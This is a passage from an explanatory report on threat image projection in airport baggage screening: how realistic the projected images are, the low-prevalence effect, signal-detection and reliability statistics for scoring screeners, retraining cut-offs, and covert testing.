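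At about the same time, without coordinating with the equipment company, the security company began to punish screeners who detected less than 80 percent of projections in a month. They could face unpaid extra hours or a wage cut. Many responded by pressing the TIP button for nearly every container, which protected their scores but kept stopping the belt. They also believed this was safer than puzzling over each bottle, because the new images were distracting them from real threats. One screener worried that she would press the button for some sweets and then "forget the knife".

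The local manager accepted the practice. The security company eventually dropped the penalties after screeners took the matter to the labour inspectorate. But the habit remained because scores still counted towards requalification and the library still contained everyday objects. Bassetti attributes the strength of the reaction to the combination of new images and new penalties. Still, a test image needs to show something a screener could reasonably treat differently from the harmless contents of a bag.

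Airports can use their own records to decide which images to replace. The view difficulty of an image is the share of its projections that screeners missed. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated this from a year's records for the images in the 2022 study. The software had projected each threat image 376 times on average, but some as few as 29 times. If screeners miss an image 10 percent of the time, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points after 376 projections and 5.6 points after 29. Some images will therefore look unusually easy or hard only by chance, or because the software projected them into unusual bags.

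Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent, since scores near the maximum make it harder to tell screeners apart. Images that nobody detects don't help to tell them apart either, but if such an image accurately shows a real bomb, the misses reveal a weakness in the airport's screening. It would make sense to exclude that image from individual scores and use it in training.

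Staff can check a combined threat image (CTI) as a finished picture, but with an FTI they can check only the threat, not the passenger's bag it will appear in.

### Projecting threats into CT scans

Airports are increasingly replacing flat X-ray images with computed tomography (CT), which produces a three-dimensional scan that the screener can rotate. This removes much of the ambiguity that helps ordinary TIP. A gun that overlaps a book on a flat image could be above or below it, but rotating a CT scan shows whether the two occupy the same space. Early attempts at TIP in CT failed because they left flaws that screeners could easily recognise.

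Wang and colleagues developed a method that tries to pack the threat into the bag plausibly. It starts with a scan of the threat object alone, supported if necessary by something light such as foam, and the software cuts the object out of its background. It then divides the passenger's bag into the space outside, the empty space inside and the contents. Next, it searches for the best position and orientation, which means choosing three coordinates and three angles of rotation. The search minimises a cost:

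*cost = overlap + 0.01 × dense points + height*

*Overlap* is the total density of whatever already occupies the space where the threat would go, plus a large penalty for any part of the threat outside the bag. *Dense points* counts the places where the threat would run into something solid or stick out of the bag. This stops the software from accepting a mostly empty position where one end of the threat would cut through a hard object. *Height* favours positions near the bottom, because a gun in an empty part of a suitcase would fall. If there isn't enough empty space, the software puts the threat in low-density material, usually clothes, where a person might well hide it.

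In a real CT scan, metal produces dark and light streaks across the image, including over nearby objects. A projected pistol without streaks would look wrong, so the software works out which X-ray paths would have passed through the metal, distorts the data along them and reconstructs the image of the bag with matching streaks.

Some bags are unsuitable, for instance because they are too small for the gun. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the cost, adjusted for the size of the threat, into a quality score from 0 to 100, which an airport could use to reject poor images before a screener sees them. They checked the score on 150 scans chosen to cover its whole range. The 102 scans they judged good averaged 82.8, and the 11 they judged bad averaged 45.7. But scores varied so widely within each group that a threshold high enough to exclude most bad images would also reject some good ones.

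In a separate random sample of 100 scans, the researchers rated 92 as good, 6 as medium and 2 as bad. A medium rating meant that a flaw became apparent only after more than two minutes of careful inspection, far longer than a screener normally has for a bag. These figures can't be fairly compared with the 24 percent of flat images with artifacts, because working screeners rated the flat images, while the researchers judged their own results. They also didn't test whether screeners find the projected threats easier to detect than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues caution that their findings from single-view machines may not apply to CT.

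## How often to insert a test and what to tell the screener

Once an airport has a library of convincing images, it must decide how many bags will get one and what the monitor will tell the screener afterwards. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports typically project a threat into about 1 to 4 percent of bags. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger reported rates of 2 percent and about 3.3 percent, and the airport that Buser and colleagues studied used 2.9 percent. The American rate is not public, and *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) describes it as security-sensitive.

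Even the lowest of these rates far exceeds the rate at which screeners find real weapons. In 1999, American screeners found about one gun per 465,000 passengers. If each passenger had one bag, a rate of 2.9 percent would make threats more than 10,000 times as common as those guns. This matters because people search differently when threats are more common.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked observers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of semi-transparent objects. The observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

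In 2007, a team led by Wolfe repeated the comparison with realistic X-ray images of baggage. Observers missed 20 percent of the threats when half the bags contained one, and 46 percent when the rate was 2 percent, about what airports use for TIP. In *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect*, Rich, Kunar and colleagues found the same pattern even with a target that people normally notice at once, a horizontal line among vertical ones.

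Signal detection theory can explain much of this. It assumes that each image gives an observer some evidence for a threat, and that the observer reports a threat when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates bags with threats from harmless bags. An observer who raises their criterion misses more threats and gives fewer false alarms, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

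Raising the criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. If a share *p* of images contain a threat, an observer who wants to make the fewest errors should report one only when what they see is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a bag with a threat as from a harmless one. This ratio is 1 at 50 percent prevalence and 49 at 2 percent, so a shape worth reporting at the higher prevalence may not be worth reporting at the lower one. The rule treats a missed bomb and an unnecessary bag search as equally bad, which no airport would accept. Screeners therefore ought to report threats much more readily than the rule suggests, even though nearly every bag they have seen was harmless.

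Godwin (2008), in *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, tested whether anything besides the criterion changes when threats are rarer. Participants searched for threats that appeared in 2, 24, 50, 76 or 98 percent of trials. As threats became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell, as one would expect from a higher criterion. Sensitivity, measured from participants' confidence ratings, showed no detectable change. But only three people took part at each prevalence level, so a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

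People might also miss rare targets because they answer "no" so often that they start doing it too fast. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of an experiment that tested this idea with a simulated baggage search in which 98 percent of bags contained a threat. False alarms rose, but people didn't speed up their very frequent "yes" answers, so a simple trade of accuracy for speed can't be the whole explanation.

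Some of the misses do seem to come from incomplete searches. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 members of the public searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence.

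These explanations can all be partly right, but they give different reasons to expect TIP to help. If screeners miss threats because their criterion is too high, TIP has to make threats common enough to lower it. If their minds wander, an unexpected test image every 30 or 40 bags might be enough to restore their attention.

### Trained screeners miss rare threats too

Screeners have more training and more at stake than the volunteers in most of these experiments, but the effect seems to occur in them too. Godwin found it in working airport screeners. Buser and two colleagues confirmed it in 2020, in a laboratory study of screeners that also tested whether breaks help during an hour of screening.

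The 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues is the most relevant to TIP. They gave 125 newly trained American officers five blocks of baggage images. In the first three blocks and the last, no more than 5 percent of bags contained a threat, and the officers got no feedback on their answers. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat and the officers got feedback. They were better at finding threats in that block, and the improvement carried over to the last block, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

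The carry-over is encouraging, since real threats at an airport will always be rare. But prevalence and feedback changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. The officers had also had three blocks of practice by then. And TIP raises prevalence much less than a block in which every second bag contains a threat. An airport that projects threats into 1 to 4 percent of bags is still within the range defined as low prevalence in the experiment.

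### Common guns and rare bombs

The overall insertion rate doesn't show how often each type of threat appears. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, asked 18 students without screening experience to look for metal threats (guns and knives) and bombs at the same time. Half of the displays contained a threat. One group of six students saw metal threats in 45 percent of displays and bombs in 5 percent, another saw the reverse, and the third saw each type in 25 percent.

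The students missed significantly more metal threats at 5 percent prevalence than at 45 percent, while misses at 25 percent did not differ significantly from either. Godwin and colleagues give the miss rates only in a graph. For bombs, prevalence had no significant effect on misses, but a combined measure of speed and accuracy was worse at 5 percent than at 45 percent for both types of threat. A threat was present half the time in every group, so a habit of pressing "absent" can't explain this. The researchers suggest that people set a separate criterion for each type of threat. The study was small, though, and each student in the two unequal groups saw the rarer type only 24 times in the sessions that counted.

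If people do keep separate criteria, adding more guns to the X-ray images won't make screeners better at finding bombs. Wolfe's team had some evidence for this in 2007, when it tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the seven, which included making people work in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly and adding common targets in the hope of helping them find rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

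Individual items can also be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the 30 ultra-rare items, which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the effect of rarity.

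By that standard, every object in a TIP library is ultra-rare. With an insertion rate of 2.9 percent spread evenly over about 250 objects, a screener at the airport Buser and colleagues studied would see each object about once in 8,600 bags. Yet airports typically report TIP hit rates of about 80 to 90 percent. Screeners presumably learn what bombs or guns look like in general and don't need to have seen each one often.

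The mix of threat types still matters. About 60 percent of that airport's images were bombs, so screeners would see a projected bomb in roughly 1.7 percent of bags, and guns, knives and everything else combined in 1.2 percent. A new kind of explosive that isn't in the library would be as rare as before. Godwin and colleagues recommend using TIP to show screeners more of the rare types. That's a reasonable inference from their results, but they did not test it. Two of the six authors worked for QinetiQ, the British TIP contractor.

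### A score that depends on the insertion rate

Inserting threats changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. A hit rate measured with projected threats in 2.9 percent of bags, or about one in 34, reflects how screeners search at that frequency. This may be the right thing to measure as long as TIP stays on, because a real bomb would arrive among the same projections. But the hit rate probably overstates what the same screeners would catch on a machine without TIP. We don't know by how much, because the experiments mostly compare prevalences of 1 percent or more with much higher ones, and nobody has compared 3 percent with a prevalence of one in several hundred thousand.

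An airport that raises its insertion rate from 1 to 4 percent may see its hit rate improve without any screener becoming better at recognising threats. Screeners may just be pressing the button more readily, which the cabin reports would not show. It would be sensible to record the insertion rate next to every score and to keep it constant during an evaluation period. Scores from airports with different insertion rates are not directly comparable.

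All of this assumes that screeners respond to projected threats as they would to real ones. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide for security practitioners, cautions that it may not yet be possible to make projections realistic enough for people to perceive threats as more common. A screener who can often tell a projection from a real object could adopt a low criterion for anything that looks like TIP and a high one for everything else. The hit rate on projections would then rise, but real threats would be just as easy to miss as before.

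### Whether TIP helps screeners find real threats

There is little evidence that TIP improves detection, although the claim is common. Buser says that TIP makes screeners more likely to detect threats and raises their motivation and attention. She cites a 2009 paper by Cutler and Paddock and Schwaninger's 2006 magazine article *Threat image projection: enhancing performance?*, which was not peer-reviewed. Riz à Porta and colleagues more cautiously suggest that TIP could work in the same way as feedback in earlier research, where feedback raised motivation and motivation improved performance on cognitive tasks. TSA told the public that projections keep its officers "focused and attentive", but gave no figures.

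None of this is a controlled comparison, which would require an airport to assign some screeners to work with TIP and others without it, then send undercover testers past both groups with the same objects. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so it remains unproven that TIP helps screeners find real threats.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If screeners caught 70 percent of test objects without TIP and 80 percent with it, researchers would need about 290 covert tests per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If TIP raised the rate only to 75 percent, they would need about 1,250 per group. TSA could have attempted a rough comparison with its own covert tests while some of its new machines ran without TIP, although those machines would have differed from the old ones in other ways, and GAO doubted the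 test results.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a controlled comparison from breast screening, where cancers are also rare. It tested catch trials, which are known cases inserted among the others, against double screening, in which two people check each case. The catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. This doesn't show that catch trials are useless, because double screening may itself help, but it gives an airport no reason to think that inserted tests would improve detection more than a second screener would.

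Inserting test images in bursts may be better than inserting them steadily. CREST's guide says that short bursts of several projections, spaced further apart, work just as well as random insertion. An airport could run a burst on a training monitor before a shift, without delaying passengers. It would first need to find out how long the benefit lasts, since officers in the 2013 study had to sustain it for only one more block. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the prevalence effect "particularly stubborn", and the evidence so far supports that description.

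### What the monitor should tell the screener

Feedback is partly a separate choice from insertion. In cabin baggage, the software has to notify the screener of a hit immediately, or a colleague will search the suitcase for a pistol that isn't there. It could store a miss and show the image in a training session a week later, although the EU rules require an immediate message.

An immediate message is useful because it shows screeners what they missed while they still remember the image, and because ordinary work gives them hardly any other feedback on threats. Feedback can also change how people search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that even false feedback reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. An airport couldn't rely on false feedback for long, because screeners would stop believing the messages.

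However, immediate messages make screeners' usual performance harder to measure. A screener who has just been told they missed a projected bomb will probably search the next few bags more carefully, so their score partly reflects how recently the software corrected them. Each message also confirms that an image was a projection, making it easier for screeners to learn the image library.

The message after a non-TIP alarm needs the most care, because a screener who learns that the software projected nothing may assume that the bag is safe. Screeners can easily make this mistake because of their experience with alarms. If 2.9 percent of 10,000 bags contained a projected threat, and screeners detected 88 percent of those threats and raised false alarms on 3 percent of the other bags, they would press the button about 546 times, and 255 of those presses would be hits on projected threats. Before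 the message appears, there is therefore a nearly even chance that the suspicious object is a threat, either real or projected. Once the screener learns that it was not projected, the chance that it is a real gun is about one in 13,500, based on the rate at which American screeners found guns in 1999.

Knives and other banned objects are more common than guns, so the chance of finding something prohibited is higher than this. Still, a screener will see the message hundreds of times and almost never find a weapon behind it. The message also rules out the harmless explanation for the object, so the bag now needs more attention. Airports can't leave this to the screener's judgement in the moment, so it makes sense to require a check of every such bag, as the airport that Buser and colleagues studied did.

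Screeners get a message whenever they miss a projected threat, but not when they miss a real one, such as a knife. If they clear a bag and get no message, that means only that the bag contained no projection. This can also mislead screeners, who may come to feel that no message means they made no mistake.

### The cost of each test

A projection interrupts the work, because the screener has to deal with the message and often inspect the bag again. If this takes ten seconds and a lane handles 200 bags an hour, a projection rate of 2.9 percent takes up about one minute an hour. A rate of 10 percent would take up over three minutes, and 50 percent, the rate in the successful block of the 2013 study, would take up almost 17.

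Extra false alarms could easily take more staff time than the projections themselves. If a higher insertion rate makes screeners report one more harmless bag in every hundred, staff on the same lane have two more bags to search each hour, which adds six minutes of work at three minutes a search. Some of those searches may be worthwhile if the same change in behaviour helps screeners catch more real weapons, but the airport can't tell whether it does without a controlled comparison.

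An airport that wants more TIP events only to get a steadier score can judge each screener over a longer period instead of raising the insertion rate.

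## Turning responses into a score and deciding how many tests it needs

Airports usually score a screener by the hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener reported. A screener who reported 46 of 57 threats scores 81 percent. Airports and authorities often calculate the rate every six months, according to Buser and colleagues.

A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a hit rate of 100 percent. Nobody could do that for long at a busy checkpoint, but a milder version is realistic. In *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe an anxious screener who has a high hit rate only because they judge most bags to be dangerous, which causes a long queue. They also suggest, without giving figures, that many screeners became much more willing to stop a bag the day after the attacks of 11 September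 2001 but no better at recognising bombs.

Regulators sometimes prefer the hit rate anyway, with some reason, because detecting a bomb matters even if the screener stopped the bag out of anxiety. But a low hit rate can come from poor recognition of threats or from reluctance to stop the belt, and an airport that wants to fix the problem needs to know which.

### Separating skill from readiness to press the button

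Signal detection theory separates the two by using the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate. It gives one number for sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), and one for the criterion, written *c*:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.842 for 80 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent. A *d′* of zero means the screener stops the same proportion of dangerous bags as harmless ones, as they would by guessing. A positive *c* means the screener is reluctant to report threats, and a negative *c* means they report them readily.

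Here are two invented screeners on lanes that each handle 200 bags an hour:

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmless bags stopped per hour | 10 | 40 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.40 | −0.22 |

A has the higher *d′*, which means A is better than B at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. B would rank first on hit rate alone, but B catches more threats only by stopping four times as many harmless bags.

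That conclusion depends on an assumption in the formula for *d′*, that the evidence varies as much among bags with threats as among bags without them. Some threats are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so the evidence probably varies more among bags with threats. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested whether this difference matters.

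Researchers asked 31 professional screeners to inspect 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint for half of the test, and for the other half were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they stopped bags, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. Among the other 21, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79 to 90 percent and the false alarm rate from 9 to 25 percent. Eye tracking suggested that these screeners looked at the threats about as often under both instructions, so the change was mainly in how they decided.

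A good measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same, but *d′* fell from 2.25 to 2.01, and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar threats. An airport that ranked its screeners by *d′* would therefore penalize people merely for being cautious.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a more general measure as well:

*dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]*

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats. If the spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and *dₐ* is the same as *d′*. In the experiment, *dₐ* with *s* set to 0.6 did not differ significantly between the two instructions. A second experiment, with 124 screeners who rated their confidence in each decision, gave an average *s* of 0.54. But *s* may differ between tasks and groups of people, so the researchers advise calculating *dₐ* with *s* set to 0.5 and then to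 1, and checking whether the conclusion holds for both.

With *s* at 0.5, the invented screener A scores 2.10 and B scores 2.15, so B is now marginally ahead. An airport could safely say only that B stops bags much more readily. Sterchi and colleagues suggest looking at the plain hit and false alarm rates first. If one screener has more hits and fewer false alarms than another, no formula is needed to see who is better. The formulas are useful only when one screener has more of both, and then the answer can depend on *s*, as it does here.

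Perfect scores need a small correction, because *z* of 100 percent is infinite. The usual method is to add 0.5 to the count of hits and 1 to the count of threats, and likewise 0.5 to false alarms and 1 to harmless bags. For a screener who caught all 25 threats, the formula then uses a hit rate of 25.5/26, or about 98 percent.

### Why cabin baggage has no proper false alarm rate

None of these measures can be calculated for ordinary cabin screening, because the reports mix false alarms with real finds and leave out the harmless bags that screeners rightly pass. Buser and colleagues ran into the same problem two decades after Hofer and Schwaninger described it. Their airport's system supplied only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those bags contained no weapon but broke a rule, for instance because the passenger had left a laptop inside or packed a bottle larger than 100 millilitres.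 Screeners are right to stop these bags, so counting them as false alarms would penalise screeners for doing their job.

Hofer and Schwaninger propose that staff record what they find after each non-TIP alarm. The airport could then subtract the real finds from these alarms to get the number of false alarms, and add the real finds to the hits. The subtraction makes sense, although someone would have to log the result of every search. Adding the finds to the hits is more doubtful because nobody knows how many real items the screener missed. The airport would be adding hits without the corresponding misses, which would make the hit rate too high.

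Hold baggage screening avoids the problem because the software can show images of whole invented bags, including harmless ones. For the hold system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, police experts chose 64 homemade bombs. Each bomb appeared in eight bags of increasing difficulty, and each of those bags also appeared without the bomb, so half of the test images were harmless.

The missing rate matters because screeners differ in how readily they press the button. Among the 333 cabin screeners in the 2005 study, the share of ordinary bags that drew a non-TIP alarm ranged from 0 to 19 percent. False alarm rates among the hold screeners also varied widely.

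Differences of that size could change a hit rate a great deal. Suppose screener A kept the same skill but became more or less ready to stop a bag. If skill is measured by *d′*, the hit rate would be 56 percent at a false alarm rate of 1 percent and 95 percent at a false alarm rate of 19 percent. With *s* at 0.5, the range narrows to 69 to 89 percent, which is still wide enough to affect who gets retrained.

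The cabin screeners differed in how often they raised alarms, but their actual hit rates varied very little. Perhaps many of the alarms were for bottles and laptops, or the projected threats were so easy that even a reluctant screener reported them. The 2005 data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the same people score well twice?

A hit rate is useless for judging individuals if it mostly reflects luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it by splitting each person's results in two and correlating the halves. The correlation is high if the people who do well in one half also do well in the other, and zero if scores are pure chance.

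TIP is an awkward test to split because the software picks threats at random, so each screener sees a different set. Hofer and Schwaninger tried splitting it in two ways, comparing each screener's hit rates on even and odd days and in consecutive periods of equal length.

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Length of study | 7 months | 16 months |
| Insertion rate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 |
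| Even against odd days, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Even against odd days, all the data | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| One period against the next | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

For hold baggage, the correlation between scores on even and odd days exceeded 0.9 once the data covered six months or more. For cabin baggage, no method gave a correlation above 0.58, and Hofer and Schwaninger concluded that the scores were not reliable enough to assess individuals.

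They offer two explanations. The cabin screeners had practised on the same standard library for several weeks before the study began, and their hit rates were so high from the start that they differed little from one another. The cabin software also inserted each threat into whichever bag was being screened, so one screener might get a pistol in an empty tray and another the same pistol under a hairdryer and two chargers. In the hold system, each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bags.

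The study doesn't settle how much each explanation contributed. Buser and colleagues point out that it didn't account for how many TIP events went into each score, that the two halves were unequal in size, and that the correlations describe scores based on only half the data. The even-odd figures for cabin baggage also seem to be averages of separate correlations for guns, knives and bombs, each of which would rest on only some of the events. That could be why they are lower than the figures for successive months. Even-odd figures would normally be higher, as they are in the hold data, because a screener's skill can change from one month to the next but hardly differs between even and odd days.

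### How reliability grows with the number of tests

The number of events matters because luck averages out and skill doesn't. Suppose screeners' true hit rates vary with a variance *T*, and that luck adds a variance *E* to the result of a single event. Averaging over *n* events leaves *T* as it is but shrinks the luck to *E/n*. Reliability is the lasting part divided by the total:

*reliability = T / (T + E/n) = n / (n + m), where m = E/T*

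The whole relationship depends on one number, *m*, which is also the number of events that gives a reliability of 0.5. This is a version of the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Its more familiar form predicts what happens when someone makes a test with reliability *r* longer by a factor *k*:

*new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

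The formula makes the 2005 cabin results look slightly better. The correlation of 0.58 was between two scores of three months each, so a score based on six months would have a reliability of 2 × 0.58 / 1.58, or 0.73. But the same calculation with the even-odd figure of 0.33 gives only 0.50 for seven months, so the study leaves the reliability of cabin scores rather uncertain.

Buser and colleagues had far more data, about 1.2 million events, and divided the four years into eight half-years. They first checked whether the formula works for TIP, because it was developed for questionnaires and tests in which everyone answers comparable questions. They sorted each screener's events by date, paired neighbouring events and randomly assigned one event from each pair to each half. They then correlated the hit rates of the two halves across screeners, repeated the random steps 10,000 times and averaged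 the results. As they increased the number of events in each half from 5 to 50, the correlation rose almost exactly as the formula predicts, so the differences in difficulty between random images evidently average out.

The reliability a score needs depends on how the airport uses it. Buser and colleagues take their standards from textbooks on testing. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups or for a first impression. If a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The table shows how many events each standard required in the first and last half-years, and how many bags that meant at the airport's insertion rate of 2.9 percent.

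| Reliability | First half-year: events (bags) | Screeners with too few | Eighth half-year: events (bags) | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 (3,200) | 16% | 189 (6,500) | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 (5,500) | 25% | 324 (11,200) | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 (12,300) | 52% | 728 (25,100) | 100% |

One entry for each half-year is enough to calculate the other two. In the first half-year, 93 events gave a reliability of 0.7, so *m* is 93 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 40. A reliability of 0.8 needs four times *m*, or 160 events, and 0.9 needs nine times *m*, or 360. In the eighth half-year, *m* is 81, so the same two reliabilities need 324 and 729 events. These figures differ slightly from the published ones because of rounding.

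Going from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the number of events needed, because each further gain means removing part of an error that is already small.

Buser and colleagues' summary that about 100 events are sufficient is true only for the 0.7 standard, and only in the earlier half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90 percent. An airport that retrains people based on their scores should look at the row for 0.8, where the average over the eight half-years was 214 events.

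The largest figures are also less certain than they look. The researchers checked the formula directly on scores of up to 50 events, and they calculated the table from correlations between scores of only 10 events each. Nobody at the airport had 728 events in the last half-year, so that figure is extrapolated far beyond the data.

More events in the same six months would make the score more reliable by as much as the formula predicts. Extending the period is slightly different, because skill can change over time. The hold screeners' scores correlated at above 0.9 between even and odd days over long periods, but only at 0.75 between one eight-month period and the next, so some of the differences between screeners had evidently changed. A score based on two years of data would be less affected by luck, but it would partly reflect how well the screener searched two years ago.

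### When nearly everyone scores well

The number of events needed for each standard doubled in four years, even though the software and the insertion rate stayed the same. The cause seems to be a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate rose, more screeners came close to the maximum, where their scores can differ only slightly.

For a screener who catches a share *p* of threats, chance variation in a single event has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*). If the average hit rate is 85 percent, that variance is roughly 0.13, and with *m* at 40 the screeners' true hit rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. If the average is 92 percent and *m* is 81, the chance variance falls to about 0.07 and the standard deviation of the true hit rates to about 3 points. Both kinds of variation shrink, but the differences between screeners shrink proportionally more.

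Buser and colleagues found that, for a given number of events, the standard error (the typical distance between a screener's measured and true hit rate) fell over the four years, so the scores in the last half-year were no less accurate than before. A high average hit rate makes it easier for an airport to tell whether a screener catches more than 80 percent of projected threats, but harder to identify its weakest tenth of screeners, because they are now only a few points behind everyone else.

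Low reliability does no harm if the scores rose because the screeners really became better and more alike, since there are then fewer weak ones to find. But if the screeners had learned to recognise the images, scores of 92 and 94 percent could hide large differences in how well they would detect an unfamiliar bomb.

A hit rate could have a reliability of 0.9 and still mainly rank screeners by how readily they press the button. Reliability reflects every lasting difference between people, and this readiness may be as lasting a trait as skill. Buser and colleagues also found that the scores predicted the results of covert tests, but this too leaves open how much of a good score is due to skill.

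### The margin around one person's score

Reliability describes a whole group of scores. A screener facing retraining, or the manager who has to decide on it, will be more interested in how far one score could be from the truth. The two are connected by a simple formula:

*standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)*

If the scores at an airport have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and a reliability of 0.7, the standard error is 3.8 points. About 95 percent of scores then lie within 7.5 points, or about twice the standard error, of the screener's true hit rate.

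An airport that hasn't calculated its reliability can estimate the margin from the number of events alone:

*95 percent margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

A score of 80 percent from 25 events has a margin of about 16 points either way, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives 61 to 91 percent. With 57 events the range is 70 to 90 percent, and with 100 it is 72 to 88 percent. Fifty-seven events is a realistic number for a monthly score, since the 2025 study averaged 345 events per half-year.

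These ranges allow for the luck of getting easy or hard images, if the software picks the images at random from the same library for everyone. They don't allow for one screener working mostly on a quiet lane with sparse trays, or for a change of library halfway through the period.

### How often chance fails a competent screener

Suppose an airport retrains every screener who scores below 80 percent, the monthly cut-off the Italian airport once used. A screener with a true hit rate of 85 percent should pass, and one with a true hit rate of 75 percent should be retrained. The table shows how often each would get the wrong result by chance.

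| Events | 95 percent range around a score of 80% | Competent screener (85%) falls below the cut-off | Weak screener (75%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 to 96% | 16% | 38% |
| 57 | 70 to 90% | 14% | 20% |
| 100 | 72 to 88% | 7% | 15% |
| 345 | 76 to 84% | 0.5% | 2% |

The competent screener does only slightly worse with 25 events than with 57, but only because 20 hits out of 25 is exactly 80 percent, which counts as a pass.

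If the airport applies the cut-off every month, the competent screener has a 14 percent chance of failing in any one month and a 59 percent chance of failing at least once in half a year. If the airport instead judges all 345 events from that half-year together, the chance of failing is about one in 200, even though the screener has done the same work and seen the same images.

The cut-off can also send more competent screeners than weak ones to retraining. Suppose that out of 100 screeners, 90 have a true hit rate of 85 percent and 10 have a true hit rate of 75 percent. In a typical month, the cut-off would flag 8 of the weak screeners and 12 of the competent ones. With six months of data, it would flag nearly all the weak ones and, more often than not, none of the competent ones.

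While an airport waits for more results, a weak screener keeps working. To limit this problem, the airport could check a screener's previous five months after a bad one, and retrain the screener only if those were poor too. It could also match the consequences to the amount of evidence. An hour with a trainer after a bad month does little harm to someone who didn't need it, but the airport should have results from several hundred events before it cuts a screener's wages or suspends them.

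Monthly cut-offs can also make retraining look more effective than it is. A competent screener who scores 77 percent through bad luck will probably score about 85 percent the next month, with or without a course. Managers who compare the two scores will see an 8-point improvement and may credit the course. To find out what the course achieved, they would need to compare retrained screeners with others who scored equally badly and had no retraining.

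These figures combine all kinds of threats. An airport that wants to know which kinds a screener is bad at detecting has far fewer events to score for each one. Knives made up roughly 15 percent of the images at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, so an average screener would see about 52 projected knives in half a year. A score of 80 percent on those would have a margin of error of 11 points either way.

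## Checking the score against covert tests with real objects

A precise hit rate is useful only if the screeners who catch projected threats also catch real objects. An airport can check this by sending undercover testers through security with guns, knives and fake bombs, then comparing the results with the screeners' TIP scores. Buser and colleagues made this comparison at the European airport whose TIP records they analysed. Screeners with higher TIP scores caught more of the testers' objects, but screeners overall caught a smaller share of those objects than of projected threats.

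### How a covert test works

According to GAO's 2019 review of TSA covert testing, a test starts with a scenario that specifies the object, how the tester will hide it and the purpose of the test. Programme managers tell the airport's federal security director and the local police that testing is about to begin. A tester then poses as a passenger and tries to get the object past security on their body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. Afterwards the testers meet the screeners and their supervisors to discuss what went right or wrong.

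The European airport ran its tests in a similar way. Auditors carried the items, and for each test a quality control team recorded the item, where the auditor had hidden it, the difficulty, the checkpoint and the type of X-ray machine. Afterwards the team looked at the recorded X-ray image and judged the difficulty again.

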